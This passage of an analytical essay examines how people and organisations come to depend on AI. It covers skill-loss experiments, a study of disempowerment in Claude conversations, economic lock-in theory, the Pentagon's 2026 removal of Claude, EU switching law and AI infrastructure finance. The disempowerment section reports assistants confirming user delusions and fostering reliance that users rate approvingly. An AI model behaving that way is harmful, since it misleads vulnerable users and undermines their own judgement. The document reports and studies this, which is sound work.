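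The experiment shows that people who had AI help with an unfamiliar tool learned less about it that day. It lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show what the participants would remember a month later, or whether they would have caught up if they had gone on using Trio at work. Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complained that people were treating the paper as proof of a broader claim, that AI makes its users slower and dumber.

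Later work supports this. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when help was cheap. The worse results could be because people who were struggling were more likely to ask, though the researchers can partly check this using the first round.

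Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website where nobody enforces a ban on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao checked which users also got into two supervised, in-person international competitions that ban AI. The results fit the idea that these competitions admit people who use AI alongside practice but not those who use it instead of practice. On Codeforces, both kinds of user can produce identical work.

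Italy's ban on ChatGPT gives some evidence on the other side. Bonabi and colleagues found that programmers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, although the result is statistically weak. They interpret this as a loss of learning, but they counted a language as acquired once a programmer had used it in a project, and a person can use a language with AI without learning much of it.

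### What 1.5 million conversations show

People also turn to AI for decisions in their private lives, where researchers seldom have a quiz score or detection rate to measure. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Anthropic was studying its own product. Raymond Douglas co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

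The researchers count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A person's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to any of these. For example, they rated the potential for distorting beliefs as severe if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

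A small AI model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings in a test were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with four levels. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| What the conversation showed | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
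| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

The last row is the closest to dependence. Sharma and colleagues treat it as making disempowerment more likely, and reserve "severe" for users who appear unable to function without AI. At 100 million conversations a day, 1 in 2,500 would be 40,000. The number of people would be smaller, since someone who asks an AI whether to shower or eat first probably asks it many other things. In about a quarter of moderate or severe cases, the user's human support had collapsed.

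A person can depend on a technology without being disempowered by it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They don't regard this person as disempowered, though the person may be thoroughly dependent. The screening also removed purely technical conversations, and software development is the most common use of Claude, so these figures would hardly include programmers who can no longer write code alone.

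To measure the trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most clearly after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. However, the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. As models improve, fewer users have basic failures to complain about, so troubling conversations make up a larger share of those that get rated.

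Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral verdicts or sent messages it had drafted, often because they regretted doing so. Users who had come to believe something false and acted on it kept approving of the conversations. Approval in the moment is therefore a poor sign that reliance is good for someone, and a developer that trains its models on such ratings could end up encouraging reliance.

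### When an organisation loses its fallback

An organisation can lose the ability to work without AI even if no employee loses a skill, because people leave. Suppose a department of 100 people sends all its work through an AI system and keeps the manual procedure on file. If 15% of the staff leave each year and their replacements learn only the AI method, 44 of the original 100 remain after five years and 20 after ten, and none of them has done the job by hand in that time.

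The written procedure goes out of date too, as the department redesigns its forms and databases to suit the AI. The department may also have taken on more work. If AI has let the same staff handle three times as many cases, they could process only a third of them by hand, even if the old procedure still worked.

People can also stop asking coworkers for help. The heavy users studied by Oh and colleagues had come to see such requests as a burden on the coworker. Some started asking people again within the four days, so the habit may return quickly as long as the coworkers are still there.

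A firm can keep its staff able to work without AI by having them do some cases unaided, though it pays for this every month and may never need it. Even this practice may not be enough. Doctors in the Polish study were still doing hundreds of colonoscopies without AI, yet they found fewer adenomas than before.

Some firms have reversed AI-led staff cuts, which shows that the option of returning to human workers can survive for a while. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia dropped a plan to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, and admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed. The payments company Klarna, which had said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, began recruiting people for customer service again in 2025. Both firms changed course early, in work that is fairly easy to hire for. Such cases are also the most likely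 to become public, because a firm that wanted its old staff back and couldn't get them would have no reversal to announce.

### How far the evidence reaches

The first link in the loop is that using AI makes it harder to do without. The evidence for this is strongest for beginners, who learned less in several experiments when AI did the work for them, though the experiments were short. One study of experienced workers found a loss of skill, but a better-designed one did not. For organisations the mechanism is plausible, but nobody has tested it by switching off the AI in a department that had used it for years and comparing the result with the department's old records.

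This section has much less evidence for the second link, that people fund, defend or build more AI because they can't do without it. The closest evidence comes from METR's reluctant developers, some of whom turned down $50 an hour rather than work without AI. But they may have refused because they found AI useful, not because they couldn't do without it, and they could have quickly switched to another company's AI.

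## What makes it hard to change AI supplier or stop using AI?

A developer working alone can switch to another company's AI in an afternoon, but a bank or an army may need most of a year, during which it keeps using a supplier it would no longer choose. Economists call this lock-in, which means that users stay with a technology or supplier because leaving takes a lot of money or effort, even if an alternative would now serve them better. They developed the theory long before chatbots existed, and debated it mostly using the examples of typewriters and nuclear reactors.

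### How an early lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies technologies that get better as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. This may happen because makers learn from each sale or because users benefit from one another. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives railway gauges as an example. A track width is more useful to a railway when more connecting lines use it.

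A small example shows how the model works. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses technology A or B for good. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everybody. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, a person from the second group compares

A: 8 + n_A  with  B: 10 + n_B

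and chooses A only if n_A − n_B is greater than 2. (At exactly 2 the two are worth the same, and the person sticks with B.) Once A leads by three adopters, people who would naturally prefer B choose A as well. Every arrival then adds to A's lead, and nobody picks B again. The same happens in reverse if B gets three ahead.

Until then, the outcome depends entirely on the order in which people arrive. The contest takes nine arrivals to settle on average. Each technology starts with an even chance, but if the first person prefers A, A's chance of winning rises to two in three, and a lead of two raises it to five in six. Arthur described an earlier version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, where he wrote that such small events "are not always averaged away", although economists usually expect them to be.

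The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose each adopter adds 2 to B's value but still only 1 to A's, and the first three people all happen to prefer A. The fourth person gets at least 11 from A and at most 10 from B, so they choose A, as does everyone after them. After 20 more people have chosen A, it is worth 31 or 33 to the next person, depending on their group. If those 20 had chosen B, B would be worth 50 or 48. Everybody would have been better off, but no individual had a reason to be the first to choose B.

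A government that wants to reverse the outcome has to act early. In the original example, where both technologies gain 1 per adopter, a subsidy of just over 1 can win back a natural B user when A leads by three, but the subsidy has to be more than 98 when A leads by 100.

### The argument over QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known supposed case of lock-in. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to typewriters of the 1870s, whose type bars tended to jam. Later machines got rid of the jamming, but by then typists had learned QWERTY. Offices therefore bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but almost nobody switched to it, even though David cited US Navy tests in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

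*The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) calls David's article a paradigm case for this way of thinking and describes the long attack on it by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard. They found the Navy tests badly designed and noted that Dvorak had served in the Navy as an expert on this kind of study. A government test in 1956 had found no benefit from retraining.

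Their wider objection was that economists had hardly ever shown a market stuck with an inferior technology. If another technology is better by more than the cost of switching to it, somebody can usually make money by organising the switch. In the example where B improves faster, a company that owned B could pay the fourth person a little over 1 to choose it. B would then be worth 12 to the next person from the second group, against 11 for A, and either technology could win again.

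The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan later tested the idea in the laboratory. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product, and concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But a laboratory market lasts only an hour or two, so participants don't build up the years of practice that typists have with a keyboard.

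David replied that his critics had confused the claim that early accidents can decide which technology wins with the claim that the winner is inefficient. The first can be true without the second. He also defended using public goods theory to explain why a change that would benefit everyone may not be worth any one person's trouble to organise. Arthur's paper is cautious about claiming inefficiency. It calls the outcome "not necessarily efficient", and its basic model assumes that neither technology has an owner who could pay people to adopt it.

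Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic searches to check several supposed myths about the keyboard's origins, and largely supported David's account of the history. It remains doubtful whether Dvorak's layout was much better, so QWERTY is good evidence that an early standard can last, but not that the standard was a mistake.

### How one reactor design took over

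Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) examines a case closer to AI, because the technology was expensive and had a few large suppliers and a government as its first customer. In the early 1950s engineers had several reactor designs, and nobody knew which would produce the cheapest electricity. The US Navy needed a compact reactor for submarines and chose the light-water design, which uses ordinary water to carry away heat and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it built on the naval work, and the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in 1957.

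In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water nuclear plants at fixed prices. They lost heavily on these sales but gained orders and experience. By the time gas-cooled and heavy-water designs were ready to compete widely, light water was years ahead. Cowan argued that light water won even though it was considered inferior to its rivals.

Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better technology to pay for its adoption. In Cowan's case, the owners of the leading technology, the light water reactor, paid, and that widened its lead. But his case also has a weakness, because no rival design ever received as much development. He is comparing a mature technology with what engineers hoped the others might have become.

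### A model, a supplier or AI as a whole

Lock-in to AI can mean that a firm finds it hard to switch models, change suppliers, or stop using AI altogether.

Suppose an insurer would have to spend $20,000 on testing to move to its supplier's newer model, $150,000 to move to a different supplier, and $2 million to rebuild a department of human claims handlers. If it changes supplier every year, it is not locked in to a supplier, but it may still be unable to stop using AI. If it stays with one supplier for ten years, that could be because switching would cost $150,000 or because it likes the product. In either case, an observer can't tell from this how much it would cost the insurer to go back to human claims handlers.

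Changing supplier is sometimes harder than giving up AI. A defence contractor might have security clearance for only one model but still employ all the staff who did the work before. It could stop using AI next week, but moving to a second supplier would take a year of paperwork.

The objection that somebody will pay for a worthwhile move is much stronger for changing AI supplier than for giving up AI. A rival supplier has an obvious reason to cover part of the insurer's $150,000 switching cost, by offering free use or engineers to do the work. Hardly anybody has a reason to cover the $2 million cost of going back to working without AI. An outsourcing firm with trained staff might offer a lower price, but no company owns the old way of working and profits whenever a customer returns to it.

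### How often firms change supplier

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Over the previous year, 11% had changed supplier, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing. This suggests that changing supplier is harder than changing to a newer model from the same supplier.

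The same report estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 32%. Shares can change this much with very little switching. If a supplier has half of a market that then becomes four times as large, it can keep every customer, double its sales and still end up with a quarter. New projects can go to new suppliers while old ones stay where they are, so changes in market share are a poor measure of how easy it is to leave a supplier.

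Many firms also buy from several AI suppliers at once. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that 37% of the technology executives it surveyed used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. They said this was mainly because different models were good at different things. A firm that uses one model for code and another for letters still relies on a single model for each job, and may find either hard to replace.

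The executives also told Andreessen Horowitz that agents were making it harder to switch. When a firm uses a model to answer single questions, it can send the same questions to a different model and compare the answers. An agent works through many steps, using instructions and checks that the firm's engineers have tuned to one model. Small differences in accuracy add up over those steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without error 82% of the time. A replacement that gets 97% of steps right, because the instructions don't quite suit it, completes only 54%. The engineers must then rewrite and retest all the instructions and checks, though a coding agent can now do much of that work, which may make switching easier again.

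Stored data also makes it hard to leave a supplier, which may hold years of conversations, documents the firm has prepared for searching, and a model fine-tuned (trained further) on the firm's own material. Staff get used to one assistant and learn which of its answers to distrust. In banks, hospitals and armies, someone has to approve a new system before it can handle confidential data, which can take longer than the technical work.

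Both surveys come from investors in AI companies and rely on what managers said about their own firms. Neither covered what would happen if a customer had to leave its AI supplier.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Defense Department had to replace Claude, a model it had built into its systems. Claude had been the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026). This gave it a head start like the one the Navy gave light-water reactors.

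The dispute began over contract terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department in January to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and refused the department's terms on 26 February.

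The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, as WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reported. Hegseth announced that he was naming the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. On 3 March he signed a formal determination that Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk" in the department's systems. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered its removal as soon as practical and within 180 days, which set the deadline at 2 September.

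In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin moving away from Anthropic's tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The military was using the tools in operations against Iran, even though it had just declared them a security risk.

Eight days after the deadline, the removal was still incomplete. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said everything on Maven, the military's main data and targeting system, had moved months earlier.

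The Pentagon took about seven months from the March order to stop using Anthropic's products, a month longer than the order allowed. It had confirmed by early October that it no longer used them. Several people told the BBC that Claude had remained in use until then, including in operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing one after integration is painful.

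Seven months is short for a military that often takes years to buy software, but the department had advantages that few customers have. The President had ordered the change, so no manager could put it off, and cost was not the main concern. The department also had an alternative, since xAI had become the second company approved for classified work shortly before the break, according to WBHM. OpenAI and Google later signed contracts for classified networks too. A hospital with two engineers and one approved supplier might need much longer.

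It is less clear how well the replacements work. Michael, who was defending his own department's decision, said that the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Another official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and got as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government computers. That official blamed missing tools more than the models. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, offered no way to build agents or connect an inbox.

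Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days of the ban, ten of the department's suppliers, all backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures, had also cut back their use of Claude for defence work and were replacing it with another service. They had little choice if they wanted to keep their military contracts.

This is fairly good evidence that a determined customer can remove an embedded model and its supplier. The Pentagon never tried to give up AI, so we can't tell from this whether it could. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and the department responded by buying from more AI companies. Anthropic's models lost a large customer, but the Pentagon's use of AI grew. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in any work they haven't run through AI at least once.

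The legal dispute continues, but it is mainly about punishment, not the right to leave. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing some military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear reflects the supplier's ability, under most AI contracts, to keep changing the product after the customer has come to rely on it.

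In October, 17 former national security officials urged the full appeals court to hear the case again. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again.

### Laws that make leaving easier

The European Union's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, is meant to make it easier to switch suppliers. It covers cloud computing and similar services, and probably most AI models that a supplier runs on its own servers. A supplier can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer must have at least another 30 days after that to retrieve its data. The supplier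 may charge no more than the move costs it until January 2027, and nothing from then on.

These rights mostly concern data. The customer can take away what it put into the service and what came out, but not material that is the supplier's trade secret or intellectual property. An insurer could therefore leave with its documents and conversation records, but probably without the fine-tuned model, whose weights belong largely to the supplier. Companies that rent out basic computing power must also take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. Suppliers of finished software have lighter duties, mainly to offer open interfaces and to export data in a machine-readable format. No law can guarantee that instructions written for one model will work equally well on another.

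Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have a documented exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. It must cover the supplier's failure or a decline in its service, identify alternatives, and explain how the firm would move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house without disrupting customers. The contract must also include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

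DORA goes further than the Data Act because it makes a firm plan how to leave a supplier before it needs to. A bank that has rehearsed the move knows roughly what it would cost and has probably found out who on its staff understands the old interface. But a bank can meet the requirement with a plan to replace one AI model with another. Even bringing the work in-house may only mean running a freely available model on the bank's own computers. Neither law requires the bank to keep people who could do the work without AI, and neither can restore skills its staff have lost.

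Easier switching between suppliers may even deepen dependence on AI in general. If a bank's AI supplier has a 5% chance of becoming unusable in any given year, the bank might well pay to keep a team of people who can take over. If it adds a second supplier that is equally reliable, fails independently and can step in quickly, the chance of losing both in the same year drops to 0.25%, and the team becomes much harder to justify.

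## Why do investors, suppliers and governments keep building more AI?

A bank that pays two AI companies instead of one gives both of them money for chips and data centres. But customers cover only part of what the industry spends. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its revenue covered less than half of its adjusted operating costs. Investors, suppliers and lenders put up the rest. Many of them would lose money if building stopped, whether or not any user depended on AI.

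### From a subscription to a data centre

A subscriber pays a developer such as OpenAI $20 a month. The developer spends some of that on answering the subscriber's questions and some on training the next model. It rents computers for both from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. The cloud companies buy chips from Nvidia or AMD, put them in data centres and sign contracts for electricity. They must pay for much of this before the subscriber's money arrives, so they use profits from their older businesses or borrow.

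If everybody stopped building tomorrow but kept running what they already had, developers would save the cost of training new models, and their customers would have no better models to switch to. (A developer that stopped alone would soon be selling an outdated model.) Cloud companies would lose what they had spent on half-built data centres, but they might be able to charge more for the finished ones.

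Chip makers would be hit much harder, because they earn money only when they sell new chips. Nvidia gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from data centres. Electricity companies would still supply existing sites, but any that had built power stations for planned sites would have to recover the cost from other customers or their shareholders.

Lenders' willingness to fund a building would depend on whether it had a paying tenant. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta owns only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion. Outside investors have to provide about $33 billion, and Meta will start renting the sites in 2028 and 2029. When Meta announced the Louisiana deal in October 2025, it said that its first lease would last only four years, but it promised the investors a capped payment if it left within 16 years and the site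 had lost too much value.

### Three trillion dollars of promises

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter.

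The companies have promised to spend far more than they already have. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy servers, power or buildings later, and it stays off a company's balance sheet until the seller delivers (Sean, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, 2026). The same four companies and Oracle have committed to $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

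Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier and over two and a half times its 2025 revenue. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that haven't started, some of which run for 30 years. The companies' combined total is only a rough measure of AI building because it includes consumer gadgets at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, the companies count commitments differently, and Microsoft's purchase figures date from June.

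It also leaves out existing debt, which has grown as cash has run short. Bank of America counted $121 billion of American bonds issued by these five companies in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Oracle's free cash flow was the first of the five to turn negative, and the company doesn't expect it to be positive again until 2028.

Long contracts can keep AI running even when demand falls short of what justified building it. A cloud company might agree to pay $10 billion a year for 15 years, then find after three years that demand is half what it expected. It would still owe $120 billion. Idle machines earn nothing, so the company would do better to cut prices until customers use them, as long as the lower prices cover the running costs. More people may then adopt AI, and some may come to depend on it.

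### When suppliers finance their customers

In October 2025 the chip maker AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with AI chips that need 6 gigawatts of electricity. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, according to AMD's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI gets this right in stages. The first comes with the first gigawatt of chips, and later stages require both more purchases and a higher AMD share price, up to $600 for the last.

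At $600 a share, OpenAI's full holding in AMD would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI could sell the shares and spend the money on AMD's chips. If investors bid up AMD's shares because of OpenAI's orders, they would in effect be paying for some of those orders. AMD's existing shareholders could also give up about a tenth of the company. Both companies now gain from further building, whether or not OpenAI's users can leave.

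AMD isn't lending OpenAI cash, which makes the deal safer for AMD than similar ones in the 1990s. In 1998, the telecoms equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend a young network company, Winstar, up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's products. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, and Lucent lost both a customer and the roughly $700 million it was owed. Oracle now plans to use supplier financing and advance payments from customers to reduce its upfront payments on projects, according to IT之家. This spreads the risk to more companies and gives them a reason to want the projects finished.

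### National growth and local taxes

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. The revision reflected AI building and software investment as well as consumer spending, according to the Axios report *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). In the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4% rate while home building shrank by 3.3%. In *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey (2026) blames data centres for crowding out housing.

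AI's contribution to this growth is easy to overstate. If an American company buys $10 billion of servers made in Taiwan, statisticians add $10 billion to investment and then subtract $10 billion as imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to national output. Trade took 3.21 percentage points off growth in the quarter, partly because of imported chips and servers (牛, 2026, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*). Household spending, which makes up about two-thirds of the economy, grew by 4.2% and contributed nearly three points.

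Some of that household spending depends on AI too. Richer families have been spending more because their shares have gone up, and investors in those shares are now reconsidering what AI companies are worth. A fall in AI shares could reduce investment and household spending at the same time. A government would have good reason to fear this, although nobody can tell from the growth figures whether that fear has changed any policy.

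Loudoun County, Virginia, just outside Washington, has a more direct interest in data centres. It has more than 250 of them (Tom's Hardware, *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*). A citizens' group calculated that they supplied 14% of the county's general fund in the 2017 budget year and 33% in 2024 (Loudoun Coalition, *Finance Work Group Report on County Budget*, 2023). Tim Hemstreet, the county administrator, put the share at 38% when he presented the 2026 budget (Blue Ridge Leader, *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*). The county's economic development office said this money came from less than 3% of the land (Rizer, *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*, 2025).

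Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget* (2026) reports, using county data, that data centres provide 45% of local taxes and 69% of the year's increase. The 45% is not directly comparable with the 38% figure for the general fund, which also includes money that isn't local tax.

Loudoun County has to keep attracting new equipment to maintain its tax income from data centres. Blue Ridge Leader reports that the county charges $4.15 a year for every $100 of assessed value, and the assessed value drops as the machines age. If the county valued $1 billion of servers at half their cost in the first year and a tenth by the fifth, its annual tax income from them would fall from about $21 million to about $4 million. The owner can restore the income by installing new servers in the same building, or the county can approve another building. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be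 hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that Loudoun has needed to keep approving new data centres for this reason.

This is the best example so far of people supporting more building because they would find it hard to do without. But Loudoun depends on taxable equipment, and it would collect the same tax if the servers only stored photographs. Its dependence therefore supports computing capacity in general, not any particular lineage of AI.

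Like Loudoun, neighbouring Prince William County collects revenue from data centres. It received about $52 million in the 2020 budget year, and Potomac Local (2026) gives a projection of $549.7 million for 2027.

European governments have a different motive, which is to avoid depending on foreign AI. At a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin in November 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned to build seven large AI computing centres, called "gigafactories", for about €30 billion. She said its wider aim of technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. These investments could make Europe less dependent on American companies, but only by building more AI. The seven centres would cost less than the $51 billion that Alphabet invested in the third quarter.

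### AI that helps to build AI

Besides bringing in money that funds its successors, AI helps build them directly. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2025 that Claude wrote the vast majority of the code used to support Claude and design the next version. Models also produce training examples, grade the answers of models in training and help researchers decide what to test.

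Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system uses Gemini models to propose computer programs, tests them automatically and develops the best ones further. In May 2025, the company reported that AlphaEvolve had made one important calculation in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The total fell so little because the rest of training took as long as before, the same kind of bottleneck that holds back software releases.

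More recent evidence concerns the choice of experiments, which is harder to automate than coding. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and to 24 human experts. Claude designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

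At 2.3 times the efficiency, a laboratory needs 43% as much computing power to get the same result. If half its computers were running experiments of this kind, it could free about 28% of the total. It would probably use them for more experiments, because its rivals could do the same. AI's contribution is no longer limited to writing code faster, although eight tasks can't represent everything a laboratory does, and somebody still has to decide which problems are worth working on.

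If Claude writes examples that train its successor, some of its habits may pass directly to the new model, even if no customer asked for them. This is still indirect reproduction, because people start the training run and choose what goes into it. It is harder to say whether laboratories depend on AI in the strict sense. A laboratory that gave up AI would fall behind its competitors, but nobody has shown that its engineers would now work more slowly than they did before AI.

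### What slows building down

Loudoun's dependence on data-centre taxes has not stopped it from limiting data centres. In March 2025 the county ended the rule that let companies build them in some areas without a vote of the elected board. It still had many earlier projects to process, and *'We've been screwed'* (Cann, 2026) reports that it issued permits for more than 10 million square feet last year. The Loudoun Coalition believes all the board's members recognise that the building boom will end. The county has also set up a reserve fund, mostly from data-centre taxes, to cushion its budget.

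A retired teacher told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 a year more in property tax to stop the data centres. Loudoun County, Virginia, expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them this year (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*). Replacing all of that would take nearly $9,000 from each of the county's roughly 150,000 households. But if building stopped, the revenue would disappear gradually, so the county would have years to adjust. Opponents argue that tax exemptions for data centres cost more than the property taxes bring in. The main exemption is from state sales tax, so Loudoun receives much of the benefit while all of Virginia shares the cost.

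By September 2026 the backlash against data centres was affecting candidates' positions in the midterm elections, according to *Data center backlash heats up* (Sowers, 2026). Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local opposition, estimated that $98 billion of American projects had been blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Those projects could still be built later or elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their electricity use and resumed under strict conditions in 2022. In the meantime, developers turned to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, which became one of Asia's fastest-growing data-centre markets.

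A shortage of electricity is harder to get around than a local ban. PJM, which runs the power grid for Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available in a future year. For the year starting in June 2027, it got 6.6 gigawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability target, even though the price hit the legal maximum. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company might have chips it couldn't plug in. Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, which suggests a supply problem rather than weak demand.

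In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began requiring new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserved, even if they used less. Requests for connections then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Developers had evidently been requesting more power than they were sure they would need, perhaps at several sites for one project, so a list of planned data centres is a poor forecast of what companies will build.

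Money may become the tightest limit on building more AI. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. The company says it is growing rapidly, and its third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year before. Two months is too short to establish a trend. But a company that spends twice what it earns needs investors to believe in its growth, and it could run out of money even while its users were still willing to pay.

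### What remains after a crash

In the 1840s, British railway investment reached about 7% of national income, according to the mathematician and historian Andrew Odlyzko. The four largest AI spenders plan to spend the equivalent of a little over 2% of American national output in 2026, though not all of it in America. Railway investors paid a deposit for their shares and owed the rest when the company asked for it. Share prices peaked in 1845 and eventually fell by about two-thirds, but construction spending kept rising until 1847 because companies kept collecting the money shareholders had promised. The trillions in today's purchase commitments could similarly keep data-centre construction going after investors change their minds.

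Many of the planned lines were never built, but Britain's railways still grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to about 6,000 by 1850. Trains ran on the new lines whether or not their investors got their money back.

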